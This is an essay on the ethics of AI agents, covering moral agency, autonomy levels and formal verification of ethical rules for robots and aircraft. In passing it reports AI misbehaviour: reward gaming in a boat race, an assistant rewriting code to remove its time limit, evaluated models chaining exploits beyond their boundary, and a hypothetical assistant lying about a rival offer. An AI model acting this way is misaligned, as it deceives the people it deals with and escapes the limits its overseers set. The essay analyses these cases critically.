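The efficacy column looks odd. A thermostat scores as high as an assistant that can spend the user's money, because warming a room is a physical effect and physical effects score higher. The assistant doesn't fit any of the environments properly. It isn't in a simulation, it doesn't handle physical objects, and it can use the bank account without going through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a computer. They gave it a 3 because it worked mainly through people but could sometimes act more directly. They describe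 the efficacy scores as heuristics, which seems right.

Goal complexity separates the systems best. The loan scorer gets a 0 because it predicts but pursues no goal, and Chai and Railton note that people do not usually call systems that only predict or classify "agents". The thermostat and the recommender each have something like a narrow goal. The car and the phone assistant must break a goal into parts, order them and trade them off. If agents need a different ethics, planning is a more likely reason than power, since a loan model can do a great deal of damage without planning.

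Any of these profiles can change. A language model that only answers questions about phone contracts becomes a different kind of system when someone connects it to a payment service, even though the model is the same.

### The argument for a distinct ethics

One can state the argument in four steps:

1. People assess an AI application by its defined outputs, for a defined use.
2. An agent chooses its own means, in situations that nobody listed beforehand.
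3. Whether conduct is acceptable depends on the means and the situation as well as the result.
4. So assessing an agent's outputs does not settle whether its conduct is acceptable, and people need standards for the conduct itself.

The loan scorer illustrates the first premise. It has two possible results, approval and refusal, and the bank can decide before anyone applies that it is willing to produce either. The remaining question is whether the right people get each result, which audits and error rates measure.

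The second premise follows from what agents are for. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The taxi also has to avoid accidents when there is no time to consult anyone. Delegating to an agent is useful because people don't have to work out the means themselves, so nobody will have approved those means in advance.

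An assistant with ten available actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences, most of which nobody has considered. There are also a vast number of possible loan applicants, but each one gets one of two results that the bank has already considered.

Some cases that Gabriel and colleagues describe in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* support the third premise. An agent playing a boat-racing game discovered that it could score more by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points than by finishing the race. An AI research assistant with a strict time limit tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit. A sceptic could reply that these agents were just pursuing badly chosen results, and that a better measure would have caught the problem. That reply is convincing for the boat-racing agent, but less so for a phone assistant that gets its user an excellent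 contract by inventing a rival offer, because the user has the contract they wanted and the assistant's method was wrong.

Checking every step separately does not solve the problem either. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that operations which seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. Signing and cancelling are each fine, for example, but not in the wrong order. Small errors also add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being acceptable and the steps are independent, the chance that all of a 50-step task is acceptable is 0.99^50, or about 60%. (Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so this is only a rough guide.)

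Applied AI ethics still applies to systems that act on their own. Audits for bias are still useful because even a symbolic agent with carefully written rules can be unfair. The 2019 Dagstuhl participants gave the example of a rule that women and children should leave first in an emergency, which is biased even though no machine learned it from data.

The fact that a system acts on its own does not mean that it is conscious, that it deserves blame, or that anyone ought to build it. The standards for its conduct need not be new, since people have long had views about how an honest employee or a careful driver behaves. Some standards might differ, though. A paper by Tarsney, which Cheong and colleagues quote, suggests that strict norms against deception might be enforceable on AI, even though nobody could enforce them on humans.

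### The delegated-action view

One objection to the second premise is that the agent does not choose anything. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that what people call agentic AI is human action delegated through software. Humans set the objectives, constraints, evaluation criteria and stopping conditions, and the system selects and carries out operations within them. On this view, an agent in the sense that matters for ethics must also be able to make commitments and answer for them, within a practice where others can challenge it. Fenoglio thinks this depends on a system's position in that practice, not its abilities, so better performance alone could not turn a language model into such an agent.

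Fenoglio tests the view on a difficult case that OpenAI and Hugging Face reported in July 2026. Models in an evaluation had pursued a narrow benchmark goal by chaining exploits that nobody had foreseen, and they went beyond their intended boundary before human monitors intervened, according to the report. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because the models did not set their own goal. People set the objective and permissions, contained the breach and answered for it.

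This is a reasonable description of the incident, but it is compatible with the argument. Fenoglio denies that the models were autonomous in the sense of setting their own goals or norms. The second premise requires only that a delegated process may reach its objective by paths that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and Fenoglio accepts this. If so, somebody has to say which paths are acceptable, whether or not the process is called autonomous.

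Fenoglio also replies that this is quality control. Aircraft develop metal fatigue without wanting anything, and engineers deal with it without a separate ethics. But everyone agrees that a cracked wing is a defect. Whether an assistant is defective if it bluffs in a negotiation, or accepts a slightly worse contract to avoid sharing the user's location data, is an ethical question, and engineers cannot test for the defect until someone has answered it. The answer might still count as part of the ethics of design.

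The delegated-action view is more convincing as a warning, because talk of what "the agent decided" makes it easy to forget who set the goal and who granted the permissions. But that concerns who must answer for the conduct, and even complete agreement with Fenoglio about that would not tell us what the assistant should do.

### Do the existing principles already cover agents?

Even if agents do make choices, we can already judge them by fairness, privacy, transparency and the other established principles of AI ethics. The best evidence for this comes from Cheong and colleagues, who searched PhilPapers, a large index of philosophy, for work published since 2023 on the ethics of AI agents and sorted the concerns in 33 papers into eight themes. Guidelines on AI ethics tend to converge on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. All five appeared among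 the themes, and the most prominent concerns matched them. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) also analyse agents largely under familiar headings such as bias, accountability and transparency.

This shows that philosophers who write about agents have not discovered a new set of values. Some of the match was probably inevitable, because a heading as broad as "avoiding harm" covers nearly anything that could go wrong with a machine. The search also required the phrase "AI agent" or "agentic AI", so it would have missed much of the research on machine ethics and multi-agent systems.

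Principles can cover a case without settling what an agent should do. Cheong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that is restricted to one folder but finds a password carelessly left in a file outside it. The agent could fix the file, report it, or stay within its instructions. Security favours acting, respect for the developer's authority favours leaving the file alone, and the list of principles does not rank the two. Principles also conflict in loan scoring, but an agent can meet a new conflict in the middle of a job.

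Several concerns in the review also do not fit the usual list well, including when an agent should break its rules and "ethical fading", where people stop noticing that a decision has a moral side. For example, a coding agent that adds a feature also sets how long the feature keeps personal data. If a developer approves the code without noticing, nobody has deliberately chosen that period. Cheong and colleagues thought these less common concerns were the most directly useful to software teams, although they had not tested their advice on any.

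The objection therefore succeeds against the view that agents need new values, but it is much weaker against the claim that people need to work out what existing values require of a system that acts.

### Degrees, and applications without a fixed use

Every scale of agency described so far is gradual. Chai and Railton divide agency into seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, forming expectations, planning and learning, and a system can have more or less of each. They are willing to call a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner agents, as long as nobody forgets how limited they are. If there is no sharp line between a vacuum cleaner and a phone assistant, it seems strange that ethics should change somewhere in between.

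Because there is no sharp line, there is good reason not to set up two separate subjects, but differences of degree can still call for different methods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. More complex goals can also call for different methods. An evaluator can check a system that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote, but has no such reference for a long plan that trades one value against another. On this view, a thermostat needs almost none of the ethics of conduct, and a system needs more of it the more it plans and acts for itself.

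The other difficulty is with the first premise, because many applications have no defined use. People ask general chatbots for recipes, legal advice and help with a break-up, and no developer could list and approve every possible output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, which could not take actions online, at 3 out of 5 for generality, higher than the robotaxi.

So the first premise, as stated, is true only of narrow applications. One could repair it by adding that a person normally reads a general chatbot's output before anything happens. The chatbot may suggest a dishonest letter to a phone company, but the user has to send it. An agent can both produce open-ended outputs and act on them, so it can carry out a bad idea without anyone reviewing it first.

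Even this depends on the person actually reading. Cheong and colleagues warn that approving a coding agent's changes is not the same as controlling them, and recommend keeping each batch small enough for one reviewer to read. If a user accepts everything a chatbot drafts without reading it, the chatbot is in effect acting as an agent, and the standards for agents ought to apply to it. Whether a system counts as an application or an agent therefore depends partly on how people use it.

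### A new ethics, or a limit on autonomy?

Two papers from 2025 draw different practical conclusions. Gabriel and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, call for a new ethics in the title of *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. The article itself is more modest. It asks scientists, scholars, engineers and policymakers to engage more with the consequences of agents, and recommends three steps:

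- Developers should test agents in conditions like those of real use, including deliberate attacks and long-term trials of their effects on users.
- They should limit what agents can do through permissions and gradual release, while improving their ability to explain and verify agents' behaviour.
- Developers and policymakers should support well-functioning systems of many agents, for example with technical standards and shared reports of incidents.

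These are sensible, but most of them extend existing practice. Two other proposals come closer to matching the title. One is that an agent should not be permitted to do anything that would be illegal for its user. This rule of conduct has no real equivalent for a loan scorer, which does not act for the applicant. As Gabriel and colleagues say, it is only a starting point, because often no law applies. For instance, lying to a phone company about a rival offer may be legal.

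The other is that agents should be aligned with users' well-being and society's norms, as well as with what users and developers intend. They give the example of a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it outside the in-house team, the only group meant to see it. It followed the instruction, but a competent colleague would have known to keep the brief within the team.

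Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face think that people should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much control passes from people to the model. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which branch of a program runs, then also which tool to use and how, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call a system *fully autonomous* if it can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints, and argue that such a system could override human control.

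They reached this position by collecting claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and asking how autonomy affects fourteen values. They found that risk grows with autonomy for nine of these, including safety, privacy and accuracy. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, they thought greater autonomy could bring both benefits and risks. These findings are structured judgements rather than measurements, since they did not count accidents at each level of autonomy. The possible benefits are also somewhat at odds with their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit".

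The bigger problem is where the paper draws the line for full autonomy. Coding agents already write, merge and deploy software. If creating and running new code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, the paper opposes a large part of current software engineering. If the agent must also escape its predefined constraints, the proposal is much narrower and permits a coding agent in a well-sealed test environment. On either reading, a phone assistant with five fixed tools is not fully autonomous because it writes no code, yet it could still empty a bank account.

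Their historical example also supports a slightly different conclusion, which is about decisional autonomy. In 1980, they write, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked other warning systems and discovered the mistake. Those computers did not write their own code, but it mattered that they did not have the final say.

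Mitchell and colleagues reply to opponents who hope that artificial general intelligence will solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They argue that even such a system should leave humans with some control. Few people in this debate would disagree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned. The difference is mainly one of emphasis. Gabriel and colleagues want rules for agents that people are going to build anyway, while Mitchell and colleagues want to prevent fully autonomous agents from being built. Mitchell and colleagues also want new ways to verify that agents stay within the limits people set, which developers would need even if nobody built a fully autonomous agent.

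## Can an artificial agent be a moral agent?

Standards of conduct normally apply to moral agents. If the phone assistant is not one, it has no obligations, and saying it ought not to invent a rival offer may just be an indirect criticism of whoever built it.

A working group at the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar tried to work out why people disagree about whether an artificial agent can be a moral agent. Fisher and colleagues report that some participants thought AI systems could clearly be genuine moral decision-makers, while others thought they clearly could not. People disagree partly because they use "moral agent" to mean very different things.

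### Moor's four kinds

Most discussions start from a classification by James Moor. The table gives the version in Moor (2009), *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, and the last column applies it to the phone assistant.

| Kind of agent | What it takes | Moor's example | Is the phone assistant one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Yes |
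| Implicit ethical | Its designers built ethical considerations into it, usually safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals | Yes, if it has fixed limits such as a cap on payments |
| Explicit ethical | It picks out ethically relevant facts in varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting | Perhaps, to some degree |
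| Full ethical | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human | Almost certainly not |

The first two kinds can be bad as well as good. Moor's example of an implicit *unethical* agent is a home computer that a virus has set up to send spam. One system can also belong to several kinds. Moor (2007) allows in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

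The explicit row is the hardest to judge for the phone assistant. Moor (2007) requires an explicit agent to have general principles that it adjusts to fit different situations, or at least to act as if it did. A language model can explain why inventing a rival offer is dishonest and weigh that against the user's wish to save money, but it might still send the invented offer if its instructions put enough emphasis on a low price. Moor also says explicit agents act *from* ethics, not merely according to it. This is harder to establish, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its choice.

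This difficulty is fairly new. As recently as 2019, Alan Winfield wrote that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. His remark appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which collects the separate views of eight machine ethicists and commentators.

Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit agents, since implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones too ambitious. He answered the objection that a machine needs consciousness to do ethics by noting that a chess computer plays good chess without it. He thought the important thing was for the machine to get the right information and process it well. He also argued that a machine does not need free will to resist temptation, as people do, because engineers can build it without the temptations. He considered machines' lack of common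 sense the most serious obstacle.

The chess comparison supports the claim that an unconscious machine can reach the right decision, but it does not show that the machine would deserve any credit for it.

### Thin and thick accounts

Some philosophers are happy to do without the credit. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. This is a *thin* account of moral agency. It sets three criteria for being an agent:

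- *interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- *autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. Suppose the phone assistant stops suggesting two-year contracts after its user complains about one. To the user, the assistant has changed its rules. An engineer who describes the entire program, including its memory, sees fixed rules with an extra note as input. So the assistant is adaptable under the user's description but not under the engineer's. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence and hold that moral agency itself depends on the level of abstraction.

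They then define morality as a threshold on the features the observer has chosen. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For the phone assistant, one might count the false statements it makes to suppliers and set the threshold at zero. A single lie in ten thousand switches would then make it evil. This is a harsh way to judge an agent, though an engineer could use it as a test. The definition does not specify what to count or where to set the threshold, and most of the ethical disagreement is about those choices.

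A *thick* account starts from praise and blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its conditions as knowledge about the world, control over one's actions, the ability to act on reasons (especially preferences one has thought about), and sentience (the capacity for suffering or joy). Not every thick account includes sentience.

The phone assistant does reasonably well on the first two. It has information about tariffs and can sign and cancel contracts. It also responds to reasons in a limited way, since it may choose differently if the user mentions travelling a lot. But Müller, the entry's author, finds it tempting to say that current AI has preferences but no real values, because it cannot reflect on its values or change them. Müller also cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who give three reasons for denying that language models are moral agents: they are not individual agents,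 they do not generate their own norms, and their interactions do not shape them. The third reason is less convincing for an assistant that remembers its user from month to month.

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that the other conditions for moral agency probably presuppose consciousness. Praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame, so it makes no sense to hold an unconscious machine to account, however sophisticated it is. Véliz (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but experience nothing. On this view, algorithms are "functional moral zombies" and not moral agents.

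Thin and thick accounts partly address different questions. Floridi and Sanders ask which things can be a source of good or bad actions, and Himma asks which things it makes sense to blame. One could accept both answers and use a different word for each. Wandmacher (2016) would reject this compromise, arguing in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's weaker kinds of agent are not agents at all.

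The Dagstuhl group placed agents on three scales (reasoning, autonomy and consciousness) instead of drawing a single line between thin and thick agents. Its minimum condition for agency of any kind was that people can coherently explain the thing's behaviour by its intentions. A dog following someone who has a sausage in their pocket meets this condition, but a falling raindrop does not. The group rated chimpanzees low on reasoning and high on autonomy and consciousness. It rated a self-driving car as perhaps intermediate on reasoning and quite high on autonomy, with no consciousness at all. Neither is simply the "thicker" agent, so a debate about whether cars are more or less like moral agents than chimpanzees would not be very productive.

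### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version tests for moral capacities in the same way. The Dagstuhl group considered two forms. In one, the judge discusses only moral issues with both parties, and might ask whether it is acceptable to invent a rival offer. The other uses virtual reality, where the judge could also see what they do.

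Virtual reality seems better for testing agents, because a system can explain honesty well and then lie to a phone company. But both forms of the test measure how closely the machine resembles people, which is an odd standard for morality. A machine that never lied might fail because the judge noticed that it was too honest, while one that lied as often as people do might pass. The group also worried that someone could use the test to set indefensible standards for human moral agents, presumably to exclude people who failed.

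Moor preferred to ask a robot to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about the right answers for a simple comparison to work. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence of its competence in that area of decision-making. This was a sensible proposal in 2009, but it is a weaker test for language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people justify themselves and can often argue persuasively for either side.

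Neither test would satisfy anyone who holds a thick account, since both assess only words and actions. Ben Byford, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks this hardly matters because, if a machine's decisions are the same either way, whether to call them moral is a question of semantics.

### The moral Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle devised the Chinese room thought experiment to show that producing the right outputs is not enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives messages in Chinese. The person uses a manual to look up which symbols to send back, and the replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle claims that nothing in the room understands Chinese, so manipulating symbols by rules, as a computer does, cannot by itself produce understanding. One influential reply is that the whole system of person, manual and stored notes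 understands Chinese, even though the person does not.

In the moral version, the messages contain moral questions, such as whether to report a friend's theft, and following the manual might produce wise advice. The argument would then be that a machine that only manipulates symbols cannot have genuine moral understanding or be a moral agent.

Many members of the Dagstuhl group found the moral version of the Chinese room less compelling than Searle's original. Searle's argument is about understanding, which seems to be missing from the room. The moral version also assumes that a moral agent must understand meanings in Searle's demanding sense. Participants without a very thick view of moral agency tended to reject that premise. Those who held such a view could accept it, but they already thought that machines were not moral agents, so the thought experiment does little to settle the dispute.

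Several members also thought that a being must be conscious to be a *moral patient*, a being to whom others have obligations, but not to be a moral agent. If they are right, the phone assistant could act wrongly even though nobody has obligations to it.

The moral room helps to separate judging advice from judging whoever produces it. Advice that keeps the person who asked for it out of serious trouble is good, regardless of what anyone in the room understood. But it would be silly to praise the person with the manual, who has no idea that anybody asked for advice.

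### Reasons not to build them

Even if artificial moral agents are possible, there may be no good reason to build any. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected all the reasons that machine ethicists had offered. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral matters without real-time human input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security.

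One reason given for building artificial moral agents was that they are inevitable, because robots will increasingly work in hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason ethically. They also describe Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only informs the human operator, who makes the decision.

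Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, answers that Corti is the wrong example because it is not autonomous. If someone automated the whole emergency service, the machine would take over the operators' moral role along with their other tasks. Society could forbid that, ignore the moral side of the job, or try to build a machine that deals with it. In this report's terms, Corti is an AI application, while the phone assistant is closer to the automated emergency service, since it does the work of a person who would have been expected to be honest. Susan and Michael Anderson similarly consider the *need* for machine ethics inevitable, but they still want people to make some decisions, for instance where there is no agreement about the ethics.

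Another reason given for building moral robots is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors prevent injuries without making either machine moral. If the aim is to prevent injuries, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" also suggests to users that it cares about them, which is deceptive and may increase sales.

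The Andersons reply that ethics is about taking the best action, which may involve harm. A robot looking after a child might rightly push the child over to stop them from running in front of a car. Adam Poulsen would put safety first but not treat it as the only concern. Poulsen imagines an autonomous wheelchair that always brakes for obstacles and can also decide to let an impatient user steer. If the user is about to hit something, the wheelchair takes back control.

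Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a good example of their own, though it may not help their case. It concerns the idea that moral machines could prevent people from misusing them. A couple have been drinking at home, the man becomes violent, and the woman tries to escape by car. The car detects alcohol and will not start. They use this to show how hard it is to say what a machine should do. But the alcohol lock is a safety feature of just the kind that they recommend elsewhere. It goes wrong because it applies one fixed rule and cannot take account of anything else, which is why some people want explicit agents in the first place. (It does not follow that a car which tried to judge the situation would do better.)

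The argument from complexity matters most for agents like the phone assistant. According to this argument, designers cannot foresee every situation a complex robot will meet, so the robot needs some moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots operate. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. They also argue that expecting a machine to be unpredictable is inconsistent with expecting the public to trust it.

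Restricting what an agent can do is good advice where possible. A phone assistant that could only search for contracts would be much safer, but the user wanted one that could switch them. Oddly, the six reasons that Poulsen and colleagues set out to discuss do not include complexity. Byford touches on it, suggesting that a system with only built-in safety features may do nothing when it meets a case its programmers left out.

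Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are more persuasive when they question the claim that machines would be better moral reasoners than people. Checking this would require an agreed standard of moral truth, and there is none. If machines were better, handing them our moral decisions could leave people out of practice at making their own. They also doubt that building such machines would teach us much about human morality, since emotion and circumstance influence people's judgements more than ethical theories do. Winfield is sceptical about using artificial moral agents in the real world, but sees more scientific value in building them, and wants to know whether anyone can model moral behaviour on a computer at all.

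The paper ends by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that "claim" ethical reasoning skills, to protect users while academics study the issues. Winfield thought this premature in 2019 because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. The moratorium would be awkward to apply now because general-purpose language models can discuss moral questions whether or not the seller advertises this, so a company could comply by changing only its advertising.

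### Is machine ethics just the ethics of design?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would replace moral machines with well-designed ones. Müller's claim that thin machine ethics is the same as the ethics of design has a similar effect.

This is right about Moor's first two kinds of agent. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, who also contributed to Poulsen and colleagues, explains why for implicit agents. A cash machine follows rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". Its programmers derived those rules from principles such as honesty, but the principles themselves are not in the program, so the machine does no moral reasoning for a separate machine ethics to study.

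The designers of an explicit agent do not make its particular decisions, and they may not even write the principle it follows. *Machine Ethics* (2007) describes research in which a machine derived an ethical principle from examples of correct judgements in a limited domain and could then use it to guide its behaviour. Choosing the examples and the method was a matter of design, but to choose well, the designers needed a view about how the machine should decide. Similarly, a hospital that writes a code of conduct for its nurses is designing an institution, but it still has to work out how nurses should treat patients.

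"Design" is also too narrow. Charisi and colleagues observe that an artificial agent has no personal motivation to behave ethically, and that the motivation comes from its designers, its users and society's regulators. The phone assistant's user might tell it never to mislead a supplier, or to save money by any means, and neither instruction is design in the usual sense.

Agents that modify themselves could be a further exception. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. If so, the ethics of design would not cover everything such an agent did. However, choosing to release a program that can rewrite itself is also a design decision.

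### If no machine is a moral agent

If the thick account is correct and no machine meets its conditions, verification hardly changes. A proof that the assistant never cancels the old contract before the new one is active concerns what the program can do, so it remains valid even if the program deserves neither praise nor blame.

The point Charisi and colleagues make about motivation is a reason to care more about verification. People behave well partly because of conscience, reputation and fear of punishment. If a machine has none of these, its designers, users and regulators need some other assurance that it will behave well, and enough transparency to see how it works.

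Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also keep safety, which they propose as the alternative to moral machines. But safety has to cover more than physical injury if it is to include a phone assistant that gives away its user's private data, and they accept such harms as real when they discuss household devices. Once safety also includes fairness to the other party in a negotiation, it looks much like the ethics they wanted to keep out.

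Accountability changes more, because the machine is no longer a candidate for blame. Moor accepted that robots could be causally responsible for what they do, but his remedy was to repair or reprogram them. The Andersons think it is good that their machines are not full ethical agents, and want the people who design and build the machines to take the blame. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis treats accountability as a separate institutional question, so a bank or a regulator can decide who answers for an assistant without settling whether it is a moral agent. There may not always be a suitable person to blame, however.

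Sifakis also gives a reason not to drop the thicker questions entirely. He argues that trustworthy agency requires not only good behaviour but also intentional action and the ability to understand the relevant norms and take them into account. These requirements matter in practice even if one doubts that any machine fully meets them. An assistant might avoid lying only in situations that resemble its tests. One that used the norm against lying when it made its choices would presumably cope better in untested situations. Engineers can investigate which kind they have built without deciding whether it is conscious.

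Guilt, remorse and deserved punishment would not apply to the assistant, and it could not make promises, at least in its own name. If it promises a phone company that its user will stay for two years, the promise binds either the user or nobody.

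## Specifying and verifying an agent's ethical choices

Before engineers can check whether the phone assistant is honest, someone has to specify what honesty requires of it. "Don't mislead suppliers" is too vague to check, but "Never quote a rival price that does not appear in the search results" is precise enough to serve as a specification. Verification checks the system against its specification, by proof, by trying every case or by testing. Validation establishes that the specification and the system are what people need. A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart-home controller that would not evacuate the house during a fire because it reasoned exactly as its ethical theory required.

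### From principle to rule

One well-developed way to write such specifications is SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others first agree on the principles that apply, such as autonomy and privacy. A robot can't act on autonomy directly, so they choose a more concrete *proxy* for it, such as consent, which the robot can obtain through voice recognition. They then write a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

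Next they look for ways the rule could undermine another principle. The user may be undressed, so they add an exception for privacy. But a highly distressed user may badly need the curtains open, so they limit the privacy exception to users who are not highly distressed.

The word "unless" causes trouble when someone translates such a rule into logic, as Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) show in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she misses it when she is in Rome. But one can add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely. Strictly, "unless" settles only what happens when the exception does not apply. SLEEC rules therefore also use "in which case" to settle what happens when it does. The curtain rule then becomes three statements that a program can apply:

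- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

### A robot that may not call for help

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, follow the method from the first list of principles to a verified design. Their example is a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In ordinary English, two of its rules are:

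- *Smoke rule*: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- *Fall rule*: when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call within four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. Someone who has slipped and feels fine should be able to refuse an ambulance. But suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. No robot could obey both. (The paper gives the length of the ban as four minutes in one place and three in another, which is a good argument for keeping such rules in a single machine-readable file.)

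A person might spot this clash when there are only two rules, but would be less likely to spot it among fifty. The software translates the rules into a formal language for describing events and their timing. A *model checker*, a program that explores every reachable state of a model, then looks for pairs of rules that the robot cannot always obey together.

A worse problem is that an unconscious user can't assent to anything, so the fall rule forbids the robot from calling for help. No two rules conflict here, so to find the fault, a tool has to compare the whole set of rules with the robot's purpose. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that does this. It checks for two kinds of conflict, redundant rules, rules that fail to prevent a harm people have listed, and rules that block something the system needs to do.

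The revised fall rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not agree to it, and only for one minute. The robot must therefore now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether anyone answers.

Adding the responsiveness condition is clearly an improvement, but the shorter ban is more debatable. It removes the conflict with the smoke rule, but a user who is awake and firmly refuses help is now protected from an unwanted call for only one minute. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The designers could have kept the four minutes and added an exception for fire. The tool can detect the conflict, but people have to decide which principle takes priority, and they may not agree. Townsend and colleagues accept that discussion can expose deeper disagreement than expected. Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project if the disagreement could not be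 resolved, and they consider that a good result.

Rules can also be consistent and still impossible to implement. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) gives the example of a nursing-home robot that must never open a window in freezing weather, but must open one whenever a dressed resident asks. The robot can obey both rules on a warm day, so they do not contradict each other. But it controls neither the weather nor the resident, and if a dressed resident asks on a freezing day, it has to break one of the rules. The paper's tool checks whether some implementation could obey all the rules whatever happens in its environment.

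Once the rules are sound, engineers can check a design against them. One candidate design had the care robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool returned a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that breaks a rule. The robot was fetching ingredients for a meal when the user fell. It took three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to obtain assent, so it called for help after five minutes instead of four. A counterexample is often more useful to engineers than a successful proof because it shows them what to fix.

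### Choosing the least bad plan

The care robot's rules cover only situations that someone anticipated. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster dealt with situations where an agent has run out of normal plans and every remaining option may be bad. Their agent flies an uncrewed aircraft.

In the definitions Dennis and Fisher restate, an *ethical principle*, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false. An *ethical policy* is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. The aircraft's basic policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself, and damage to property.

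In an earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues explain how the agent uses its policy. They use a symbolic *BDI* agent, short for beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). They assume that its ordinary plans are ethical and that engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent compares the plans by these concerns, starting with the most serious.

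In one case, an aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three options. Higher numbers are worse.

| Plan | Concerns the plan might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

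The field with people is the worst option because it is the only one with a 5. The other two plans each have one 4, so the agent compares them at the next level down. It lands on the road because the power lines also have a 3 and the road doesn't.

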